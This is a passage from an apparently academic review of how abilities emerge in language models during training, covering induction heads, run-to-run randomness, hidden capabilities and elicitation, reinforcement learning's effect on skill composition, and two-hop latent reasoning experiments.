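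*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that longer contexts delay induction heads. Both results match the direction predicted by Zucchet and colleagues' theory. But Baherwani and colleagues' toy tasks use fixed positions, whereas an induction head must find its target by content. They warn that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

More attention heads also sped up learning in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads give the network more chances to find it. This might explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier, although larger models differ in many ways besides having more heads.

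In a preliminary experiment, 160-million-parameter models trained first on nested brackets or cell patterns and then on ordinary text. They tended to learn to complete a word from earlier in the prompt sooner, but they didn't consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner. The experiment used only four random seeds.

### How chance can turn a slope into a jump

Random success during training also changes how emergence over model scale looks. Most scaling graphs show one finished model per size. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some task, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises gradually with size:

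| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score of all runs | One series of models | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 48% | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The two series each show a jump, but at different sizes. The average over many runs rises smoothly. In one series out of ten, the model would succeed at size 3 and then fail at size 4, which could look like a loss of ability caused by scale.

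*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this pattern in toy models. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

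There was also a real threshold in network size. The first successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A typical series, with one run per size, would probably miss them and overestimate how large a network the task requires.

The same study tested pretrained models in a limited way. Training a language model from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test. They repeated this with 80 seeds.

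With 10% MMLU data in the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two groups. One scored near zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. The two groups also remained distinct in the loss, a continuous score. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or above on the same mixture.

This is evidence that the pattern transfers, but for a modest ability. A model scores near zero on a four-option test when it doesn't give a valid option, so the models differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The experiment also measured recovery after damage, which may differ from learning during pretraining.

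### How much repeated runs agree

Pretraining is much more stable overall than these results might suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size had similar average accuracy, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training. On most measures, models of every size began improving at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. This is close to the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

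The shared schedule may contribute to this common timing. Models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, near the end of warm-up, when every run gradually increases the size of its updates.

Training runs can also disagree on particular questions even when their average scores are stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. On a four-option test where two runs would agree 25% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Two runs can therefore have the same score while succeeding on different questions. This would be expected if runs acquired many small abilities at times that differed from run to run, but unstable guesses on questions that neither run can answer would also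 produce disagreement.

Testing with a single prompt makes the jumps in the Pythia study look cleaner than a broader test would. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several string-repetition prompts, the same model solved them at different points in training. A score averaged over the prompts would have risen more gradually, for the same reason that loss averaged over many skills stays smooth. The ten largest runs all passed the original test, but only seven repeated the string correctly on every prompt.

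In those seven runs, however, any two prompts shared, on average, about 6 of their 16 most important heads. The overlap, measured as the shared heads' portion of all the heads in either set, was nearly five times what would be expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the copying procedure once but learn to apply it to different prompts at different times.

Checkpoint spacing limits how well researchers can distinguish abrupt rises from gradual ones. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a rise spread over 900 steps could look instant. Such a rise would still be quick at step 50,000, where 900 steps is under 2% of the training so far, but at step 2,000 it would take up nearly half.

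The models are also far below the scale of the best-known cases of emergence. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 410-million-parameter model took about 7 × 10^20 operations. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose sharply at about 27 times that amount. Since larger Pythia models learned to repeat strings earlier and more reliably, chance may have little effect on such simple abilities in models trained at that scale. It could still matter for harder abilities that appear in only some runs, but testing this would require several full training runs of a much larger model.

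## Whether models have capabilities before prompts can draw them out

Most of the timing results above count a capability as present once a model answers an ordinary prompt correctly. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, argue that a model can have a capability before it passes this test. They compare a neural network to a bilingual person who usually speaks one language, so a listener may never hear the other.

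Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, most simply through ordinary prompting. A hidden capability is an ability that ordinary prompts can't bring out but another intervention can, such as changing the model's internal activity. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and at consistent points in training. If so, a test score may jump only because prompts have started to bring out an ability the model already had.

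### The path through concept space

Their toy model is another generator of coloured shapes. Its training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and none of small blue circles. Each prompt was a list of numbers that gave the circle's colour and size.

Park and colleagues tracked the network's drawings in a concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. When they asked for small blue circles, the horizontal axis showed how reliably the drawings had the right colour, and the vertical axis showed how reliably they had the right size. Small blue circles belong in the top right corner, small red ones in the top left and large blue ones in the bottom right.

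The speed at which the network learned a concept depended on its concept signal, which is how much the picture changes when the concept does:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of concept values, zᵢ is one of them, and G is the process that turns the list into a picture. Switching from red to blue changes the pixels much more when the colours are vivid than when they are greyish. With more contrast between the two colours, the network needed fewer steps to colour the unseen combination correctly. It also learned size faster when the two sizes differed more.

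The stronger signal also shaped the network's early mistakes. When size had the stronger signal, the network at first generated small red circles, the nearest class it had trained on, when prompted for small blue ones. Its path then turned sharply towards the correct corner. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the turn happened.

Park and colleagues reproduce the shape of these paths with a simple set of equations. In them, the drawings move towards a target, which itself moves from the memorised class z̃ to the correct class ẑ:

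target(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

The equations set the target to the memorised class well before time t̂ and to the correct class well after it. They therefore assume a switch around t̂, and describe the network's turn without explaining why it happens.

### Interventions at 6,000 steps

Park and colleagues suspected that at the turn the network could already vary colour and size separately. They tested this on checkpoints with two interventions. One changed the network's activations. The network converts each prompt into an internal vector h before drawing, and they strengthened the part of h for "blue" and weakened the part for "large":

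h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

The other intervention exaggerated the prompt. For example, the researchers asked for a blue with red, green and blue values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

Both interventions produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy at about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the colour from half the training prompts for red triangles and then asked for blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

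In the toy network, the seed had a large effect on when ordinary prompts worked but little effect on when the interventions did. If language models behave similarly, some of the random variation in onset times across the Pythia runs may reflect how well prompts draw out an ability rather than when the model acquires it.

However, the comparison favours the interventions, because Park and colleagues report the best result from five strengths of exaggerated prompt and searched over 16 combinations of α and β for activations. Gradual learning could also explain the result. If the network already responds to a request for blue, but too weakly, it might draw something purple. Asking for more blue would then push the drawing past the classifier's boundary sooner, even if the network had no complete hidden ability.

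That explanation is incomplete. The same interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, and both began to work at about the same time in every run, close to the sharp turn in the path. Something relevant probably did change inside the network then.

Park and colleagues also replaced the component that converts prompts into h in earlier checkpoints with the version from the final checkpoint. In some runs, this produced small blue circles from about the same point in training as the other interventions did, which suggests that the network spent the remaining steps learning to connect prompts to concepts it could already draw. In other runs, the replacement didn't work.

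### Photographs of women in hats

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. When given ordinary prompts for women with hats, the network mostly drew women without hats, and these prompts still didn't work after 2 million training steps. When they changed the network's activations, it drew women with hats, and accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. At least by this measure, a capability could therefore stay hidden for a long time.

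The result of a test with smiling women was less clear. The path again turned towards the unseen combination, and the main text describes this as successful generalisation. But the appendix states that the network hadn't fully learned the combination after 2 million steps.

The photographs are more realistic than coloured circles, but the network is still small. Park and colleagues also show that exaggerated prompts can help Stable Diffusion generate unusual combinations, which they call a proof of concept. They tested no language models, so we need other evidence to tell whether the hypothesis transfers to them.

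### How elicitation can add an ability

Researchers look for hidden capabilities in language models by changing the models' activations, fine-tuning them on a few examples, or taking many samples. Each method can add some of the ability it seems to reveal.

If adding a vector to a model's activations produces the right answer, that answer may have come from the vector or the search for it. This can happen when researchers compute the vector from correct answers, or try hundreds of vectors and keep the best. To check, they can run the same search on an untrained network and on a checkpoint from before the ability supposedly appeared. They can also try random vectors of the same length, and choose the settings on one set of prompts before measuring success on another. Park and colleagues' interventions failed before 6,000 steps, which serves as the earlier-checkpoint control, but the researchers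 don't report tests with random vectors or with settings fixed in advance.

The same concern applies to moving components between checkpoints, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, because the moved component includes the effects of later training.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can teach a task rather than reveal an existing ability. Researchers who argue that it revealed an ability usually say that a few examples couldn't have taught so much. Testing this argument requires a comparison with a model that lacks the ability, such as a much earlier checkpoint or a network of the same size with random weights. If the comparison model learns just as quickly from the same examples, the examples taught the task. If only the original model learns quickly, pretraining supplied something useful, although that could be a head start rather than the complete ability. Researchers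 can also fine-tune on examples that have the same format but don't require the ability, to check whether the model had failed only because it gave answers in the wrong form.

Sampling leaves the weights and activations alone, but it gives luck more chances. If each sample is correct with probability p, at least one of k independent samples is correct with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

AIME, an American mathematics competition, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Researchers can control for luck by reading the reasoning behind correct answers, by using tasks that are nearly impossible to guess, such as writing a program that passes many tests, or by measuring how often a model finds the answer without seeing the question.

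### A test with made-up words

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on language models. It tests whether a model combines definitions in the prompt or copies a similar example.

In one prompt, an invented language marks "small" with -il, "big" with -or, "one" with -um and "many" with -nak. The prompt shows each ending separately and then three combinations: "small one gib" is gib-il-um, "small many vok" is vok-il-nak, and "big one zud" is zud-or-um. The model must complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", gives wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't memorise them.

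Of 17 finished models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size alone didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied the answer while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

To find out what controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities:

m = log p(correct) − log p(copied)

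They then prevented the model from attending to particular words when it produced its answer. Blocking the misleading -um from the closest example changes m a lot if the model relies on that example, and blocking the requested value, "many", does the same if the model relies on the request. The model has shifted to relying more on the requested value when blocking that value changes m more than blocking the -um does.

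The table gives the approximate order of events during the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B. Apart from the change of control, the dates come from curves fitted to the checkpoints' scores.

| Event | Threshold | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the new word | 85% of prompts | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for "big" or "small" alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has shown | 50% | 224 billion |
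| Gives the right ending for "one" or "many" alone | 70% | 338 billion |
| Control passes to the requested value | Larger effect when blocked | 336–630 billion |
| Picks the missing form from four choices | Above chance (25%) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form without choices | 15% | 3.6 trillion |

With a new set of prompts, control passed in the same interval, and choice accuracy passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens.

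By 630 billion tokens, the model could produce each ending and relied more on the request than on the misleading example, but it was no better than chance at picking the missing form. This is good evidence of early precursors, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

But the results count against the idea that the model already has the full ability and that a tendency to copy merely hides it. If copying were the only obstacle, suppressing it should produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues silenced the attention heads that most favoured copying in OLMo-2-7B. This shifted the balance between the two answers but didn't create the ability to combine the definitions.

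The researchers continued pretraining SmolLM2-360M, a model that copies, for about a billion tokens while penalising ten copying heads for attending to the misleading ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about a third to below 1%, but the model never wrote the missing form. In other runs, they replaced 3% of the training text with documents that defined endings and then used them. After those runs, the model wrote the missing form on 65% to 84% of prompts.

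In some models, copying hid a little of the ability. When Yang and colleagues disrupted 16 induction heads, which continue repeated text, in Pythia-2.8B, the model wrote the missing form on 11% of prompts, up from 5%, which is still far from a complete ability.

In a test closer to Park and colleagues' intervention, Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. Pythia models then wrote the newly requested combination 59% to 69% of the time if the prompt had already shown it, but at most 8% of the time if it hadn't. Qwen3-8B, which combines definitions well without help, did so 91% of the time. Changing activations brought out the unseen combination in the toy image generator but rarely did so in the language models that couldn't already write it.

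During pretraining, Pythia-1.4B never chose the missing form more often than chance. After at most 50 fine-tuning steps of 32 examples each, it chose that form over 90% of the time. Fine-tuning probably taught Pythia to combine parts it already had, rather than revealing a hidden capability, since the other interventions on Pythia models found almost no sign of one. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint on the same examples would help to test this, but Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

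The order of events in the table appeared in full in two of the other training runs that Yang and colleagues followed, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, but not in an older OLMo run. There, accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens, while control fluctuated until 2.3 trillion.

OLMo-2-7B itself provides a more serious exception. When short codes replaced the made-up words and endings, the model picked the missing combination more often than chance by about 143 billion tokens, a tenth of the training it had needed with words. It passed the 15% threshold for writing the code freely at about 131 billion tokens, and the change of control came at about the same time. Much of the long delay may therefore come from the difficulty of building an unfamiliar word. So a different prompt could show the model combining definitions long before the original test did, which is a modest form of hidden capability.

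### Whether reinforcement learning reveals skills or creates them

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to make models better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If the base model (the model before this stage) could already produce the correct solutions, reinforcement learning may only make them more frequent.

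In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasoning abilities models show after reinforcement learning are already present in the base models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

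An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful on problem A, but it no longer solves problem B. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

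The researchers checked whether a base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. For 25 grade-school problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time, they read all the reasoning that led to correct answers and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME, they found one for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is unlikely to explain them because guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

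Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, but they checked this on only two problems. They don't rule out adding abilities after pretraining, since a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did solve problems beyond its base model's range. They also leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

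In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion with a more controlled task. A language model learned to predict what various functions do to a string of letters. After reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, it could handle new pairs of functions and chains of more than two. The gain carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's component skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

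However, the training problems had to involve combinations. In an online summary of the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions improved performance on those functions but not the ability to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k result holds only on tasks the base model already does fairly well given many attempts, where training can add little.

Other studies mostly agree that practising skills separately isn't enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on the separate mathematical skills they had practised, but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills helped much less with combined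 tasks.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is an exception. Its 4-billion-parameter model was trained to write programs that simulate moving objects. Each training problem involved one skill, such as simulating a rotating object or a moving box. The model's success rate on several pairs of skills it had not seen combined rose from nearly zero to between 60% and 70%. The paper suggests that skills may be easier to combine in programming than in symbolic mathematics, which is plausible because a program can often contain two procedures side by side.

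Training on combined problems also helps with material closer to ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the model needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. On chains of three problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 74% accuracy, compared with 46% when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. This is evidence that the finding about string functions extends to larger models and less artificial tasks. But the experiment compares two kinds of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the base models couldn't have solved the chains with enough attempts.

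In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025; a different Park) studied which combinations of skills a model learns first. The model had to build a calculation from given numbers to reach a target. It learned to solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and to use new forms of calculation. It mastered calculations that split the work evenly before those that stacked one operation on another, so difficulty depended on both the number of parts and how they fitted together.

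Two papers from 2026 limit Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had learned the separate steps of some algebra problems gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. When fine-tuning had first included chains of two, reinforcement learning produced large gains on the longer chains. The paper says this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

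*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with strings. On chains of four functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. In another run, fine-tuning on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as the run that used only reinforcement learning.

Both sides can be right about their own experiments, because whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a five-step problem in 0.24% of attempts, so it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. For a ten-step problem, that chance is only 0.6%. If training raised the reliability of each step to 95%, the model would solve the five-step problem in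 77% of attempts and the ten-step problem in 60%. By the pass@k measure, training would have sharpened an existing ability to solve five-step problems but created a new ability to solve ten-step ones, although both gains came from the same increase in per-step reliability.

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a base model would produce nearly any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this for astronomically large numbers of attempts but reply that they used a practical number. Their result is therefore informative about what a developer could get from a base model by sampling. It is weaker evidence that training taught the model nothing, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts lacks something that a reliable model has.

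The difficulty of the first training problems may also explain why the studies of combining functions disagree. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which a model that knows both functions may occasionally get right. The two 2026 papers used longer chains, which a model that hasn't practiced combining functions may almost never get right. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the correct answers in the first batches of training, then repeating the failed runs with chains of two functions.

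## Whether models can chain two facts without writing the steps

Joining two remembered facts resembles applying two string functions in a row, except that the model has to recall both facts from its training. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model can write Lennon's name first and then recall his spouse, but to answer directly it has to get from the song to Ono without writing anything in between.

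Researchers call these two-hop questions. The claim that answering them directly is a separate ability comes from toy experiments.

### Training far past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on a dataset about 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts for each. The training data stated all 40,000 facts separately. It also included many inferred facts, each of which combined two stated facts without naming the bridge entity that linked them. The researchers set aside 5% of the stated facts and built these inferred facts only from the rest.

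In the main run, the network had memorised the training data after about 14,000 steps but had never answered more than 9% of new two-hop questions correctly. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. This delayed success is called grokking, and it is a form of emergence over training time.

The delay depended on the ratio of inferred facts to the stated facts that could be joined. The ratio was 7.2 in the main run. At a ratio of 18, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio had no such effect.

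Wang and colleagues explain the effect by how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2 inferred facts to each stated fact, a network that memorises everything must store 8.2 items per stated fact. A network that joins facts needs at most two copies of each stated fact, however many inferred facts there are. Training penalises large weights, which favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner.

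The result at a ratio of 18 is less impressive than it sounds, because the network had seen about 95% of all possible combinations. Each fact in this world leads to an entity with about 19 other usable facts, so the highest possible ratio is about 19. At a ratio of 7.2, the network had seen about 38% of the combinations.

Even after 2 million training steps, the network never learned to combine two facts that it had seen only individually, never as part of an inferred fact. Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the order of its layers. The trained network recalls the first fact in its lower layers, forms a representation of the bridge entity, and recalls the second fact in its upper layers. It therefore needs a copy of the second fact in the upper layers, but training doesn't encourage it to store one there unless that fact has come second in a training example. When the task was to compare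 two entities, the network could recall both facts in the same layers, and it succeeded with facts it had never seen in a comparison.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, examined the first and second links of a chain separately in a similar toy world. Facts that had appeared only on their own in training eventually worked as the first link but never as the second. When the researchers kept certain facts out of the second position in the training questions, the network failed on new questions that needed them there, even when it had been trained to use them as the first link.

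Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data small networks needed grew exponentially with the number of links, while the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, 40,000 facts form about 800,000 chains of two and 16 million chains of three.

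### Invented facts in pretrained models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) studied the question in pretrained models by fine-tuning them on invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models had to say where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer as a demonstration. For another 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers tested the models on these chains.

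Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they answered without writing the steps, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen also assigned the correct answer no higher probability than answers to other questions.

Other arrangements worked better for Llama 3 8B:

| Source of the two facts | Direct two-hop answers |
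|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among unrelated facts | Above chance |
| First invented, second from pretraining | About 20% correct |

In the last arrangement, fine-tuning taught the model facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language. Answering each question meant combining one of these with a fact learned before fine-tuning, such as who created that language. The model could recall over 99% of the facts from fine-tuning and about 65% of the earlier ones. If combining them took no extra ability, it should have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, roughly three times as many as it did.

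The toy results fit most of this pattern. The arrangement that succeeded with separately learned facts paired a new first fact with a second fact that had probably been used in many ways in ordinary text. When both facts were invented, the second fact had never been the second step in a chain, and models always failed under that condition in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

The storage argument also predicts the failure. Each demonstrated chain consisted of two stated facts and one inferred fact, a ratio of 0.5 inferred facts per stated fact. A network has to store three items whether it memorises the chain or learns to join the facts, because joining them requires a second copy of the second fact. Learning to join them therefore saves no storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to learn two-hop reasoning.

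But their attempt to store the facts in the right order counts against the toy-model explanation. They trained Llama's first 12 layers on the first facts and the next 12 on the second facts, so that the second facts would be stored in the later layers, where chaining requires them. The model still failed to chain the facts. Storing them in the right order is therefore not enough, at least after this kind of fine-tuning.

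Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the training text also included joined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about most of this group. The best GPT-2 model was 76% accurate on questions about the rest of the group. On questions about people who had never appeared in joined facts, accuracy was 1% to 2% in every version, although the same GPT-2 model still reproduced 82% of the separate facts about them.

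The 76% accuracy may not come from joining facts at all. Accuracy was high only when the training text included joined facts that left out the friend's name, which state the answer directly. When every joined fact named the friend, accuracy was 2%. Accuracy on three-hop questions was 1% even for people who appeared in the joined facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to join facts.

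### Varied contexts or ready-made answers

Natural facts could be easier to join for two reasons. First, natural text uses each fact in many contexts. Lennon appears as the singer of "Imagine", a member of the Beatles and the father of Sean, and a writer may mention his birthplace or spouse after any of these descriptions. By the storage argument, a model saves a lot of space by keeping each fact about him in a form that works after all of them. Second, some document may already state who married the singer of "Imagine", so the model can recall the answer without joining anything.

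Rewording alone doesn't seem to provide the kind of variety that helps models chain facts. Five reworded and reordered biographies per person were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's network to answer questions about single facts, but 30 wordings per fact didn't help Balesni and colleagues' models combine two facts. If variety does explain when models can chain facts, they probably need to see a fact used together with other facts.

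To rule out memorised answers, researchers can search the training text for documents that mention both ends of a chain. Balesni and colleagues consider this too unreliable for a corpus the size of a pretraining set, and cite earlier work that attributes much, but not all, of the success on real two-hop questions to memorised answers. They invent the first fact instead, such as a fictional person's favourite language, so that no pretraining document can link that person to the language's creator.

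Even then, a model can sometimes guess the answer from a person's name. In one example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Her favourite language, Scala, is harder to guess this way. The 20% average covers 17 sets of facts, so a few names that hint at the answer are unlikely to explain it.

Another method is to change a real fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used two-hop questions from MQuAKE. In this test, researchers might teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask who heads that person's country. Before the facts were changed, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered slightly more than half of 213 such questions correctly. After fine-tuning on a changed first fact, they stated the new fact correctly 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly.

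Ready-made answers could explain part of that gap, because they would help only with the original facts. But Shi found a problem with how fine-tuning stored the new facts. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where the model starts to use the bridge entity, its representation of "that person's country" was no closer to Japan than before fine-tuning. Replacing this representation with the one the model forms on reading the word "Japan" raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%.

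Shi then added a training term that makes the two representations match. The three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions about changed facts, more than they had answered with their original knowledge. They couldn't have read these answers during pretraining, so the second link can work without ready-made answers. However, the method makes the first link easier because it trains on phrases that the test questions also use, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. The bridge was also always something the model already knew, so it is unclear whether the method would help with Russ and Hay, where the bridge is invented. The work is a single-author preprint.

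### Whether the bridge appears inside the model

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used the logit lens to examine what happens inside models when they answer correctly. The logit lens converts a model's internal state at each layer into the words the model would predict from that state. If a model finds a word's opposite and then translates it into Spanish, the English opposite should appear in the middle layers before the Spanish word does.

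When Llama 3 3B had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, a signal for the intermediate result appeared inside the model. For "bogus", the intermediate result would be "authentic" and the final answer "auténtico". But when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear. The signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong in 82% of examples, and its presence was only weakly related to accuracy.

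The best predictor of how often the intermediate result appeared was how the model represents words. For some tasks, adding roughly the same list of numbers to the representation of every input gives the representation of its answer. The more closely a task fit this pattern, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). The model could have learned such a direct link between input and answer from documents that contain ready-made answers, but Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't examine the training text.

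The logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the model represents in a form the lens can't decode, and it can detect one that the model doesn't use. In Ye and colleagues' toy network, a similar test identified the bridge entity 92% of the time during the first phase of training, when the network could barely answer new two-hop questions.

The two-step mechanism therefore transfers to large models only for some tasks. Wang and colleagues' network first memorised inferred facts and later learned to combine stated ones, whereas a language model seems to use both methods at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues that found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

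### Larger models and more data

In Wang and colleagues' toy setup, larger networks needed fewer training steps but still couldn't combine facts they had only seen individually. Size has helped more in language models. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it knows both parts. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one. But the gap was no smaller in the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion-parameter model.

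Some of the improvement may come from memory, since larger models memorize more answers. Memory can't fully explain the improvement on two of the four tasks, which involve arithmetic and translating opposites, but Khandelwal and Pavlick combined the four results. The gap was much smaller when models could write out their reasoning, at 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o. All these models are well behind the best of 2026, so the figures may understate how well current models answer directly.

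The amount of training data also seems to matter. Allen-Zhu tested models on prompts that contained all the necessary facts, with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then a question. After training on a trillion tokens, 8-billion-parameter Transformers answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on far more text, beat chance on a different task with the facts in the prompt, even when they were mixed with ten unrelated chains. The tasks differ too much to tell whether training data or task difficulty explains the difference in results.

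The toy result correctly predicted that a model can know two facts without being able to join them, and that a newly learned fact can come first in a chain. Its prediction that such a fact can't come second is still untested in pretrained models. When Shi changed the second fact in a chain, ordinary fine-tuning gave 81% to 89% accuracy, which appears to contradict the prediction. But Shi trained a separate set of extra weights for each test case, and a model that has just learned one new answer may give it to almost any related question. When the changed fact came first, 25% to 56% of the models' mistakes were the newly taught word itself. Teaching one model hundreds of invented second facts at once would make that shortcut useless. If the model could then reach those facts through bridge entities it already knew, the prediction would be wrong for large models.

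## Whether compositional theory can forecast sudden capability gains

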